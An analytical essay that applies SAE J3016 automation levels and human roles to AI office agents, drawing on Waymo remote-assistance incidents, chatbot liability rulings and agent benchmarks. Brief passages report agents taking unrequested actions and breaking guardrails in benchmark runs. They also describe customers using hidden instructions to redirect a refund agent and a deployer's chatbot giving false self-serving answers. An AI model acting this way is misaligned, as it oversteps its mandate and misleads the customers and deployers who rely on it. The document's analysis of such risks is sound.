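All seven companies assured Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. A case in Austin, Texas, casts doubt on this. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop then, and an empty Waymo car coming the other way did so.

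The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car did. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and it later added an incident from 25 March to the investigation, according to Talk1370, an Austin radio station.

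Under J3016, the employee gave only advice, and the car remained responsible for the driving. In practice, the employee's answer determined what happened, because the car had stopped correctly and moved off only after receiving it. A car can reject bad advice when it has its own evidence of the danger. Waymo has published a video in which a car waits before following a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. In Austin, the car's query was about the fact that made it unsafe to proceed, so the car presumably had little basis for rejecting the answer.

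Markey's staff ask whether the employee held a US driving licence, since about half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines and need only a local licence. This employee was in Michigan, so a licence probably wasn't the problem. Markey's staff also ask whether a slow connection delivered an outdated picture. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't establish whether this happened.

A refund agent would be in much the same position if it asked a clerk whether a photograph showed a broken lamp. If the clerk wrongly answered yes, the agent would pay, because it was relying on the clerk to find out. But if the clerk approved a $250 refund on a $90 order, ordinary code could compare the two numbers and block the refund. A deployer can therefore protect an agent from bad advice only where the agent or its software has another source of information.

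### When the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes requests confirmation from a person before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, which led to a backlog, and some cars waited at intersections for a response. Fortune (2025) described videos of others stopped in the middle of an intersection while traffic swerved around them.

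Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages in the area affected by the December power outage, The Voice of San Francisco, a local news outlet, reported from a city hearing in March 2026. Each lasted at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*), for a total of at least 53 hours. Just over 800 cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., an average of about two stoppages per car.

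People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative spoke of a "small number of instances" when state regulators asked about this. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo eventually suspended the service and resumed it a day later, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

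The total work doesn't obviously explain the backlog. If each of 7,000 crossings had required a 20-second answer, that would have taken about 39 hours of staff time, and 70 people working from noon to 11 p.m. provide 770 hours. More likely, the requests came in bursts, took much longer than usual to answer, or included many from cars that were stuck for other reasons.

Even a slight overload produces long waits if it continues. Suppose the staff can answer 60 requests a minute and 66 arrive. The backlog grows by six a minute, so after half an hour 180 cars are waiting and a new request takes about three minutes to reach the front. If some of the waiting cars block others, which ask for help too, the backlog grows faster still. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suspects that something like this happened. He notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so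 staff might have needed to free particular cars first. He has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and suggests that they can worsen delays more than a staff shortage would.

A shared pool of staff works well when cars need help at different times for unrelated reasons. The power cut gave hundreds of cars the same problem at once. Adding staff is one remedy, but Waymo has also tried to reduce requests by giving its cars data on regional outages, so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. It was already revising its rules for confirmation, which dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and offers fewer robotaxis when they are stretched.

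The stoppages also raise the question of whether the cars met the definition of Level 4. Smith argues that a car is Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help, but arguably Level 3 if it simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't. A defender of Waymo could reply that J3016 allows a minimal risk condition to be a stop in the car's own lane, which is why Smith has campaigned for four years to add a minimum standard to the definition. The defender could also say that levels depend on what the designers intended, so one evening's failures don't change them. This is less convincing, because asking for confirmation at a dark signal was part of the design.

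### Whether the help is asynchronous

Help is usually called asynchronous when the person who asks and the person who answers needn't be available at the same time, as with email. Robotaxi support is only partly asynchronous. Remote staff don't watch the cars, but they have to be at their desks, and a car that needs an answer may be holding up traffic. May Mobility gives its remote staff a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work and keeps their phones out of reach, rules that make sense for people who must respond at once.

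| Arrangement | Does a person watch throughout? | How soon is an answer needed? | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver with a Level 2 feature | Yes | Immediately | The car may crash |
| Remote fallback-ready user, Level 3 | No | Within seconds | The car may have to stop in its lane |
| Remote assistant, Level 4 | No | Within seconds or minutes, to keep traffic moving | The car should be safe but may block the road |
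| Clerk with a queue of refund cases | No | Often by the next day | The customer waits |

"On demand" describes robotaxi support better than "asynchronous". In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the car continued braking and stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote employee then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The car had to brake without waiting for an employee, but it could wait for one to decide where it should park.

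For the refund agent, this difference in timing is mostly an advantage. A robotaxi operator needs enough staff for its busiest minutes, day and night, while a shop whose cases can wait until the next day needs only enough for an average day and no night shift. The cautious refund agent in the earlier example escalated about 2,600 of its 10,000 cases a month. If each takes a clerk six minutes, the work comes to 260 hours a month, or a little under two full-time jobs. Watching all 10,000 conversations live, at ten minutes each, would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly eleven full-time jobs.

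The advantage disappears if the cases can't wait. If customers expect a person to join the chat within a minute, the shop has to staff for its peaks, much as Waymo does. A shop whose agent tells customers "a colleague will be with you shortly" has in effect chosen this more expensive arrangement.

Refund cases can also surge. Suppose a batch of lamps is faulty and 2,000 customers write on the same day. At six minutes each, two clerks would need about 13 working days to get through the 200 hours of work. If some of the lamps are smoking, a queue that was safe the day before becomes dangerous, even though the agent escalated every case correctly. The shop could copy Zoox and limit what the agent takes on when the queue gets too long. More importantly, it would have to sort the queue by urgency, as Waymo began to do for operational problems after the power cut.

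### What the person needs to know

Waymo's staff can answer within seconds partly because the car sends a narrow question about a scene they can see. Motional's cars send a proposed plan, which the employee can approve or replace. In either case, the employee doesn't need to know where the trip began or what the passenger said earlier.

A clerk who opens a refund case the next morning has more to reconstruct, including what the customer wanted, what the agent has already promised and whether any money has moved. The customer may no longer be there to answer questions. A good handover note might read, "Customer wants $250 for a lamp with a cracked shade; photograph attached; nothing paid; the rules seem to allow a full refund." The clerk might then need one minute instead of six.

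But a short question also makes it easier to give a wrong answer quickly. Feng and colleagues worried that users would approve agents' requests without thinking, and a summary that recommends a refund makes this more likely. If the agent has misread the photograph, its summary will contain the same mistake. The clerk needs easy access to the original messages and pictures, and a reason to look at them. Waymo checks a sample of its employees' answers for quality. When an employee makes a mistake, it immediately suspends their certification until they complete more training. A shop could at least check a sample of approved refunds against the photographs.

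A remote answer can also be out of date by the time it arrives. A robotaxi checks its surroundings again before it follows a suggested path, because the road may have changed while the employee was looking. A clerk's approval may arrive a day late, after the customer has sent the lamp back or got a refund from their bank. The agent should check that the facts behind the approval still hold before it pays. This check is easier for a refund than for a car in traffic, because ordinary code can look up the payment record.

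### What robotaxis refute, and the objection that remains

Robotaxi fleets show that driving automation doesn't always need a live supervisor. Waymo has about 43 vehicles for each person on duty, so its support staff can't be supervising every vehicle continuously, whatever the undisclosed number of requests. The fact that nobody watches an AI agent as it works therefore isn't enough to reject the comparison with driving automation.

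Operators can leave a robotaxi unwatched because it is supposed to handle urgent events itself and stop safely if no one answers its request for help. The fleets therefore don't show that occasional help is enough for every system that can ask for it. In San Francisco, many cars stopped without crashing but blocked the road, so stopping safely proved harder than the companies' letters suggest.

The greater difficulty for agents is that remote staff mostly learn of a problem when the system requests help. In Austin, the car at least detected that something about the bus needed checking, but a data-entry agent that misreads a date sends no request. Cars also miss problems, but other drivers, passengers and the police can see a car in the wrong place and call the operator. A company that wants to support its data-entry agent only on request needs automatic checks in place of those witnesses.

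## Who plays which role: users, customers, deployers and support staff

A refund handled by an AI agent can involve at least four parties: the customer who asks for it, the shop that deployed the agent, the clerk who helps with difficult cases, and the company that developed the language model. J3016 defines roles for the people around an automated car, and these look easy to transfer to agents because most depend on what a person does, not on any part of the car.

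### How J3016 assigns roles

SAE International recognises five human roles: driver, fallback-ready user, remote assistant, passenger and dispatcher. The passenger rides in the vehicle but has no part in operating it, and the dispatcher puts a driverless vehicle into service.

The roles don't overlap, but one person may move through several in a single trip. With a Level 4 freeway feature, the person in the driver's seat is a driver on the way to the freeway, a passenger while the feature is on, and a driver again after the exit. Where someone sits doesn't determine their role. A person in the back seat who parks the car by holding down a button on the key fob, while watching for obstacles, is a remote driver.

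The system's design and the instructions to the user determine a person's role, regardless of what that person actually does. Just as an inattentive driver is still the driver, a clerk who approves every refund without opening the photographs still has the job of checking them. The shop's check isn't working, which calls for a different remedy from having no check.

The weakness of this approach is that a design can assign people a role nobody could perform. If a shop sends one clerk 300 refunds an hour to approve, the clerk has 12 seconds for each, but the assigned role stays the same. Carmakers can at least check whether people are doing their part. SAE International calls this monitoring the user, and considers it most useful at Levels 2 and 3, where people may come to rely on the system too much. A shop could record whether clerks open the photograph before they approve a refund, or mix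 in a few test cases with known answers.

J3016 also lists the work of running a driverless fleet, which is separate from the driving:

- checking that vehicles are ready, and putting them into service
- authorising each trip, including payment and route
- handling emergencies, breakdowns and customers' requests, and arranging remote assistance
- dealing with the police, emergency services and other authorities
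- taking vehicles out of service, and repairing them

One organisation may do all of this, or several may share it.

### The people around two office agents

The table matches the parties around the two example agents to the closest roles in J3016.

| Party | Refund agent | Data-entry agent | Closest role in J3016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | The shop | The company that receives the invoices | Dispatcher |
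| Support worker | Clerk who advises the agent or takes over a case | Clerk who deals with invoices the agent sets aside | Remote assistant, or remote driver after taking over |
| Outside party | Customer | Supplier | Passenger, in part, for the customer; none for the supplier |
| Model developer | Company that provides the language model | The same | None |

The deployer's role carries over well from driving automation to AI agents. In J3016, a vehicle may complete many trips in a day after a single dispatch. Likewise, the company dispatches its data-entry agent once, when it switches on the automatic trigger, and each invoice that arrives afterwards starts a new trip. The list of fleet work is also useful because a deployer could name who is responsible for each item. Someone has to retest the agent after a model update, switch it off when it misbehaves and answer a regulator's questions.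 When a shop builds its agent on another company's platform, each company may assume that the other is doing these jobs.

Support workers also fit the driving automation roles, as long as a person's role depends on what they are doing and not on their job title. The owner of a small shop might act as a dispatcher when switching the agent on at nine, as a remote assistant when telling it at noon that a photograph shows a cracked lampshade, and as something close to a remote driver when taking over an angry customer's conversation at three.

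None of J3016's user roles fits the model developer. The nearest party in driving is the manufacturer, which decides a feature's ODD and level and defines its proper use. But the company that trained the language model probably doesn't know about the shop's $100 limit. The shop sets that limit, so it does part of the manufacturer's work as well as the dispatcher's. Waymo also does both kinds of work, but it develops its own driving system, while the shop has to vouch for an agent whose most important component it rents and can't inspect.

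### Customers and suppliers

Like a passenger, a customer wants a result without doing the work. But some driverless vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger can ask for a destination, and perhaps demand a stop, and can't otherwise affect how the vehicle drives. The refund agent, however, has to read what the customer writes to handle the case, and the same message can be a request, evidence and an attempt to redirect the agent. The shop could replace the conversation with a form that offers five reasons for a refund and a button for uploading a photograph. This would make the customer more like a passenger, but it would also make the agent less useful to anyone whose problem isn't on the list.

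The passenger and the robotaxi company also usually want the same thing, which is for the car to arrive. A shop's AI agent may instead have to deal with a customer and a shop that disagree about what it should do. The customer may want $90 for a lamp they broke themselves, against the shop's rules and at its expense. The shop can also be in the wrong, for instance if it tells its agent to discourage valid claims.

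In *Relational Archetypes*, Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet (2026) compare how people interact with automated vehicles and with AI agents. They say the same interaction can be both assistance and competition, depending on which people are counted. A robotaxi assists its passenger while competing with a taxi driver for the fare. They also describe an agent that moderates a website and may delete comments against their writers' wishes, which is classed as confrontation. Their scheme is preliminary and leaves open which people to count, but it shows that driving involves conflicts of interest too. However, a robotaxi can carry its passenger without dealing with the taxi driver, whereas an agent handling refunds has to settle the conflict between customer and shop as part of its task.

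The data-entry agent has no passenger, but delivery vehicles don't have one either, and robotaxis often drive empty. The suppliers are more like other people on the road. SAE International gives the examples of a police officer who tells drivers over a loudspeaker to ignore a stop sign, and a driver who flashes their headlights to invite someone to overtake. Both influence an automated car without becoming its remote driver, because they only create conditions that the car senses. A supplier who sends an invoice influences the agent in much the same way.

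Some of the agent's mistakes also harm suppliers. If it enters a $900 invoice as $90, the supplier is $810 short. Pedestrians are in a similar position. A car can hit them, but they have no role in J3016, which describes only who does the driving. However, a pedestrian may see the car coming, while a supplier may not find out about the error until the payment arrives.

### A clerk approves while the customer waits

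Feng and colleagues describe the relationship between an agent and its user in more detail than J3016 does. For each of their five roles, they specify controls that the agent must offer.

| User's role | What the user does | What the agent must offer |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs the work, with the agent's help | It acts only on request or after approval |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Either side can hand over a task, and both can see the progress |
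| Consultant | Contributes expertise and preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback, though not necessarily to take over |
| Approver | Removes obstacles and signs off important actions | Requests for approval, under conditions the user can set |
| Observer | Reads the activity log | An emergency off-switch |

Their example of an agent writing a research report shows the difference between a consultant and an approver. The agent might ask a consultant what the report should contain, but with an approver it chooses a casual, bullet-pointed format itself and asks only for confirmation. J3016 doesn't separate these levels of involvement, because a remote assistant may do anything from confirming a fact to giving the car revised goals.

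Suppose the shop now lets its agent pay a $250 refund once a clerk approves it, and a customer is waiting in the chat for the answer. Under J3016, the clerk is giving remote assistance when telling the agent that the photograph shows a crack, but deciding that the shop should spend $250 is closer to authorising a trip, which belongs to fleet operations. SAE International keeps remote assistance separate from decisions about where a vehicle goes and when it starts, even if one person handles both. The distinction would help the shop because a clerk who can see the photograph well enough to judge it still needs the shop's permission to spend the money.

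Feng and colleagues' scheme handles this case less well. They define the user as whoever makes the initial request, here the customer, so the clerk has no role. If the shop stopped requiring the clerk's approval, the agent would be spending $250 unchecked, but its level of autonomy under the scheme would not change, because the customer's involvement would be the same.

One could instead count the shop as the user, since it gave the agent its standing task. The clerk would then be approving on the shop's behalf. This description is sensible, but it leaves out the customer. The definition covers chains of requests, so a chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialised agent becomes that agent's user. But the definition doesn't cover a person who joins halfway through to approve something.

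This ambiguity can affect how strictly a company controls its agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses the five roles as one input to a risk rating. An agent whose user is only an observer automatically counts as high risk, while an approver points to medium risk. The data-entry agent might therefore be rated medium risk if the assessor counts the clerk who releases its entries each morning as the user, and high risk if the assessor counts a manager who only reads the logs. The refund agent would probably be rated high risk either way, because it can carry out transactions.

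The word "user" is also ambiguous. In J3016 it includes dispatchers and remote assistants. In Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, a law firm's commentary on a German case, the user is the company that put the chatbot on its website. If a contract requires "the user" to approve large payments, "the user" could be the customer, the clerk or the shop.

### Who answers for an agent in law

SAE International assigns roles for technical purposes and warns that words such as "driver" and "operator" may have different legal meanings. Calling a clerk a "remote assistant" doesn't determine who is liable for the clerk's mistakes. The few courts and tribunals that have ruled on chatbots have mostly looked at who made the chatbot available to the public.

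The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked two flights at full price, and Air Canada then refused the discount.

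Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. In J3016's terms, it treated the customer, Moffatt, more like a passenger than like a driver who has to supervise the system.

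A German court went further into how such software works, in a case that the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought against Aesthetify, a company offering beauty treatments. Aesthetify's chatbot had falsely said that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It gave three false answers about their qualifications, each ending with an offer to book an appointment, so the errors favoured the deployer. According to the judgment, which the association published, Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that a contractor had built and trained it, and that the training material contained no false statements about the directors.

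On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected these arguments. Aesthetify had set the chatbot's limits. After the complaint, it had also stopped the false answers by having an instruction and a keyword filter added, and the court took this to show that it had enough control. The court prohibited the false statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final as of June, because the court had permitted an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

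People who never used the software can also have a claim. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* describes a temporary injunction in which the Regional Court of Munich barred Google from spreading false statements about two publishers in its AI-generated search summaries. Like the data-entry agent's suppliers, the publishers were affected by the software's mistakes without having asked it anything. But Google both developed and deployed the software, so the case offers little guidance on how to divide responsibility between a shop and the developer of its model.

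DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar ruling in the United States as of June. However, a 2025 California law, AB 316, prevents defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't decide which of these parties should pay, and a defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else shares the fault.

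DLA Piper suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability for what companies' chatbots say, meaning companies would be liable even if they weren't careless. The Canadian decision doesn't go that far, because it held the company liable for not taking reasonable care. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a defence. Both decisions concern software that gave out information, so they apply fairly directly to a refund agent that promises money, but less so to a data-entry agent that doesn't communicate with anyone.

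Agency law, which governs when one person's acts bind another, could supply a more general rule. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, as it would a human employee who signs contracts for a company. A legal commentary, *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, distinguishes actual authority (what the business allows the chatbot to do) from apparent authority (what the business leads a reasonable customer to believe the chatbot can do).

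On that approach, the $100 cap limits the refund agent's actual authority. If the agent promises $250 to a customer who has never heard of the cap, the shop might still have to pay. It could reduce this risk by displaying the cap at the top of the chat. A customer who used hidden instructions to get the promise would have a weak case, because they could hardly claim to have reasonably relied on it. The approach therefore treats honest and dishonest customers differently, which J3016 has no need to do for passengers.

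### Naming responsible parties in advance

UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) provides for naming the parties responsible for driverless cars in advance, whereas courts decide who was responsible after something has gone wrong. Each authorised vehicle would have an "authorised self-driving entity" with general responsibility for keeping it safe and legal. CMS, in its *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, expects this entity will usually be the manufacturer or developer. For journeys with nobody in charge inside the vehicle, a licensed operator would be responsible for detecting and responding to problems. Both the entity and the operator would need to be reputable, financially sound and competent.

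The UK Act also defines a "user-in-charge", who is in a position to take control but isn't driving. They aren't criminally liable for how the car drives itself. They are still responsible for other things, such as unpaid tolls and where the car is parked if they leave it. They can lose their protection if they don't take over in time when the car signals that they must.

In return, the car must make its demand noticeable, including to people with disabilities, leave enough time to respond, and deal safely with a person who doesn't. J3016 imposes no such requirements. A similar rule for agents would help the clerk who has 12 seconds per refund, because the shop couldn't blame the clerk for failing at an impossible job.

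None of this has been tried in practice. The provisions on authorisation and licensing were not yet in force on 12 June 2026. The government's target for full implementation is 2027, according to a summary by Carrilho updated in September.

The role of self-driving entity would be hard to copy for AI agents. A car's developer can vouch for the whole vehicle, but a language model's developer doesn't know the refund rules of a shop that uses the model, and the shop doesn't know much about the model. The operator's duty to detect problems would transfer more easily. A company with that duty couldn't wait for its data-entry agent to report a problem and would have to reconcile the totals itself.

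Interface's liability scale shifts responsibility from users towards developers as agents become more autonomous. The Canadian and German decisions place it on the deployer instead, and Aesthetify did not avoid it by arguing that its chatbot was autonomous. Whether a deployer can then recover its losses from the developer may depend on their contract.

### Whether opposed interests break the comparison

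Defenders of the driving comparison can argue that roles are the part of J3016 that transfers most easily to AI agents, because they depend so little on what the agent can do. An ODD is of little use if the agent can't recognise the domain's limits, and fallback needs something to trigger it. But before the agent handles its first case, a shop can decide who tests it, who may approve a refund and who can switch it off.

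Critics can reply that these roles leave out whose wishes should prevail. J3016 contains a few rules of precedence. A Level 3 system must hand over the driving when its user asks, while a Level 4 system may delay until the car is out of a tight bend. But these rules cover when a handover is safe, and the user and the system share the goal of avoiding a crash. They don't settle whose wishes prevail when a customer demands $90, the shop's policy forbids it and the clerk would like to make an exception.

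This objection shows that the list of roles is incomplete, not useless. A customer's lie doesn't change who deployed the agent or who is supposed to check it. The shop needs to rank the roles by authority, so that a clerk can override the policy up to, say, $300 and a customer can't override it at all. It also needs a role that J3016 lacks, for people such as customers and suppliers who may make requests and supply evidence but have no authority over the agent. This role is easy to define, but it works only if the agent can tell evidence from instructions, so this part of the scheme does depend on the agent's judgement.

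Roles can be harder to assign for a narrow agent than for a broad one. The refund agent has far fewer tools than a coding agent, but it involves a more complicated set of people. An engineer who runs a coding agent on their own project makes the request, sets the permissions and approves the changes, so there is no customer whose interests conflict with the deployer's. Feng and colleagues' five roles suit that arrangement well, and several of their example products are coding tools.

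## What a level number would say about an agent's reliability

If a vendor advertised the refund agent as "Level 4", under J3016 that would mean only that the agent does the whole job within its ODD and can stop safely without anyone's help. SAE International states that the standard implies no judgement about how well a system performs, though many buyers would take the label as a mark of quality. A buyer who wants to know how often the agent gets refunds wrong needs other evidence.

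### Rules that most borrowers leave out

A level reflects what a feature's maker designed it to do, so SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level. Stopping safely in 500 tests doesn't show whether a car's designers expect a person to be ready in case the next attempt fails.

For the same reason, a few failures don't automatically change a level. A Level 5 system remains Level 5 after it meets a road it can't handle, and a prototype designed for Level 4 is still Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. By this rule, an agent the shop designed to work alone is Level 4 even during a trial month when a clerk approves every refund. This could mislead a buyer, since a month's trial can easily last a year. The buyer should ask how the agent runs today as well as what its maker intends.

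An outsider can still show that a claimed level is wrong. A system that relies on a person for fallback, even occasionally, is not Level 4, so a critic could refute the vendor's claim by finding one kind of refund that a clerk has to stop before a deadline. Counting wrong refunds would not refute the claim.

The levels are also categories, ordered only by how much of the work the system does without a person. According to SAE International, a higher number doesn't imply better or more sophisticated technology. Enclosed airport shuttles, for example, are at Level 4. By the same reasoning, a refund bot that accepts five fixed reasons and queues everything else could be Level 4, while a coding agent that can rewrite the shop's whole payment system would be Level 2 if an engineer has to watch for its mistakes.

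SAE International rejects fractional levels such as "2.5" and "partial Level 4", even for a Level 3 feature that can stop safely in most conditions. Suppose a refund agent can leave 99% of its escalated cases in a queue without harm, but the other 1% need a quick response. The shop still has to keep someone on call at night, so the agent is Level 3, not "Level 3.9".

### Whether the number is still worth having

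A critic can argue that these rules make the number useless for agents. If a simple bot scores 4 and a brilliant programming agent scores 2, a buyer can't tell from the scores which is more capable, more dangerous or more likely to make a mistake. Most people will read the number as a grade however the standard defines it, so publishing it could do more harm than good.

Defenders can reply that the number works as intended within a usage specification, which also states the ODD. A shop that reads "Level 4, for refunds of up to $100 on the shop's own goods, in English" knows that nobody needs to stand by for those cases. An engineer who reads "Level 2, for changes to the payment software" knows to supervise every change. These descriptions help people plan their work without encouraging them to compare the two agents.

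The defenders are right about planning, but a usage specification leaves out reliability. Two refund agents could have the same level and ODD, and both could stop safely whenever they noticed a problem, while one made a mistake once in a thousand cases and the other once in ten. SAE International expects makers to draw on their design, development and testing when they assign a level, so a buyer can reasonably ask what the testing found.

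### Scores on customer service and office work

The best-known tests of customer-service agents are the τ-bench family, made by Sierra, which sells such agents. A second language model plays the customer, the agent uses tools to work on a mock company's records, and a program checks whether the records end up correct.

Some of these tests have become easy. The top models solve 99.1% of tasks on the *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a list of results from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Agents do much worse when they also have to find the rules. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* describes a banking test with 698 documents, in which a typical task requires about 19 documents and nine or ten tool calls. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, and the agent has to recognise that the two policies interact and that their order matters. In March 2026,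 the best model solved 25.5% of tasks on the first try. Qwen3.8 Max has since reached 51.3%, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*.

Finding the right documents is only part of the difficulty. In the March tests, agents still solved only about 40% of tasks when Sierra gave them the relevant documents. Many models also took the correct action and then added one nobody had requested, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card.

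*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) covers a wider range of office work, with 555 tasks in nine areas of business, such as retail, travel and payments. To pass a task, an agent must meet every check on its actions, its reply and the final records. In one run of each task, 16 systems scored between 64.3% and 83.6%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash scoring highest.

Customer support was by far the hardest area, with an average score of 56.4%. The best system in that area, a self-hosted model called Muse Glimmer 30B, scored 68.0% but ranked only twelfth overall, so a shop that chose its refund agent by the overall ranking would have missed it.

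Strict checks matter because an agent's reply can pass even when the task as a whole fails, as happened in 650 runs. One agent put a $15.50 purchase through twice. Its reply, its actions and their order all passed, and the error appeared only in the customer's loyalty points, which were 310 instead of 155. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, agents obeyed them in 91.2% of runs but did the whole job correctly in only 66.8%.

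Other office tests show the opposite problem, in which agents finish the job but break a rule. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) draws on workflows from the automation company Zapier, where one task may involve a customer database, an inbox, a calendar and a messaging service. On *AutomationBench-AA*, Artificial Analysis' version of the test, Gemini 4 Neon completes 94% of the objectives. Its score falls to 79.3%, still the highest, when only objectives completed without a guardrail violation count. A much older model, Gemma 3 27B, has no violations, perhaps because it gets so little done.

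These scores are lower bounds on what a careful deployer could achieve. The tests mix many kinds of cases, but a shop could limit its agent to simple cases and add checks in ordinary code. Some tests also contain errors. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the 50 tasks in the original airline test have known faults, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies, so an agent could lose marks for a correct answer.

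In other respects, the tests are easier than real work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business workflows with a simulated customer who always cooperates. A real refund agent also has to deal with customers who lie about damaged items.

### Succeeding every time

A single score doesn't show whether an agent succeeded by luck. Researchers therefore run each task several times and count only the tasks on which the agent succeeds every time, a measure called pass^k for k tries. An agent that succeeds on 90% of independent tries has about a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding eight times in a row.

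Pass^k is easy to confuse with pass@k, which usually means succeeding at least once in k tries, but the two can differ greatly. In tests by Li and colleagues, the model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.7% of single tries. It solved 89.4% of tasks at least once in 20 tries, but only 10.9% all 20 times.

The table compares results from repeated tries on several tests with those expected if every task were equally hard and every try independent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports the GPT-4o figures from the original τ-bench. *BizAgentBench* (2026) is another test of long business tasks.

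| Source | Model | One try | Tries | Success on every try | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond pass@1* | GPT-4o | 61% | 8 | 25% | 2% |
| Sierra | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 4 | 20.6% | 2% |
| *BizAgentBench* | GPT-6 Sol | 61.3% | 3 | 40.0% | 23% |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.5% | 3 | 78.2% | 63% |
| Li and colleagues | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 20 | 17.6% | Under 0.01% |
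| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 20 | 47.5% | 0.03% |

Every model was less reliable than its single-try score suggests, but much more reliable than the simple calculation predicts, because failures cluster on certain tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved nearly half the tasks in all 20 tries and failed only on the rest.

The repeat figure doesn't affect a shop's total number of mistakes. Each customer brings a case once, so an agent with a 90% success rate will get about 1,000 of 10,000 cases wrong whether or not the failures cluster. But clustering determines whether the shop can do anything about those mistakes. If the agent always fails on orders with two discount codes, the shop can exclude those orders from the ODD, but no restriction will help if it fails on a random tenth of ordinary refunds.

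This supports the case for narrow agents, because a deployer can in principle keep the tasks that an agent does reliably and send the others to staff. The same model can also perform very differently on similar kinds of work. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 68.6% of the retail tasks written by Li and colleagues but only 8.3% of the car insurance tasks. An average over both would be a poor guide to either, just as a car's record on freeways is a poor guide to how well it parks.

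Reliability can also change which model is best. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* has 80 tasks in which an agent answers quantitative questions from spreadsheets and documents, with five tries at each task. Inkling 2 Small has the highest single-try score, at 71.3%. GPT-6.2 Astra solves the most tasks on all five tries, at 62.5%. Since Astra's single-try score can't be above 71.3%, its score drops by at most nine percentage points when all five tries must succeed. Astra is probably the better model for work that nobody checks.

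### Failures too rare for a test to find

Suppose the refund agent passes 1,000 tests without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. A failure rate of up to about 0.3% is therefore consistent with the perfect result at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a large retailer with 10,000 refund cases a day could have about 30 failures a day, and the shop, with 10,000 cases a month, could have about one a day.

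As a general rule, an agent that passes n tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 3/n. With a perfect score on all 555 tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, the rate could still be about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 succeeded 20 times out of 20 on many tasks, but its failure rate on any one of them could still be about 14%.

How much this matters depends on the harm. Abbas and colleagues argue that a deployment's tolerance for failure should depend on the consequences of failure, not on an ordinary benchmark error rate. They recommend a very low tolerance for irreversible actions in customer support. Suppose the shop decides that its agent may disclose one customer's address to another in no more than one case in 100,000. To show by testing that the agent meets this limit, the shop would need about 300,000 tests with no such disclosure, which is as many cases as it handles in two and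 a half years.

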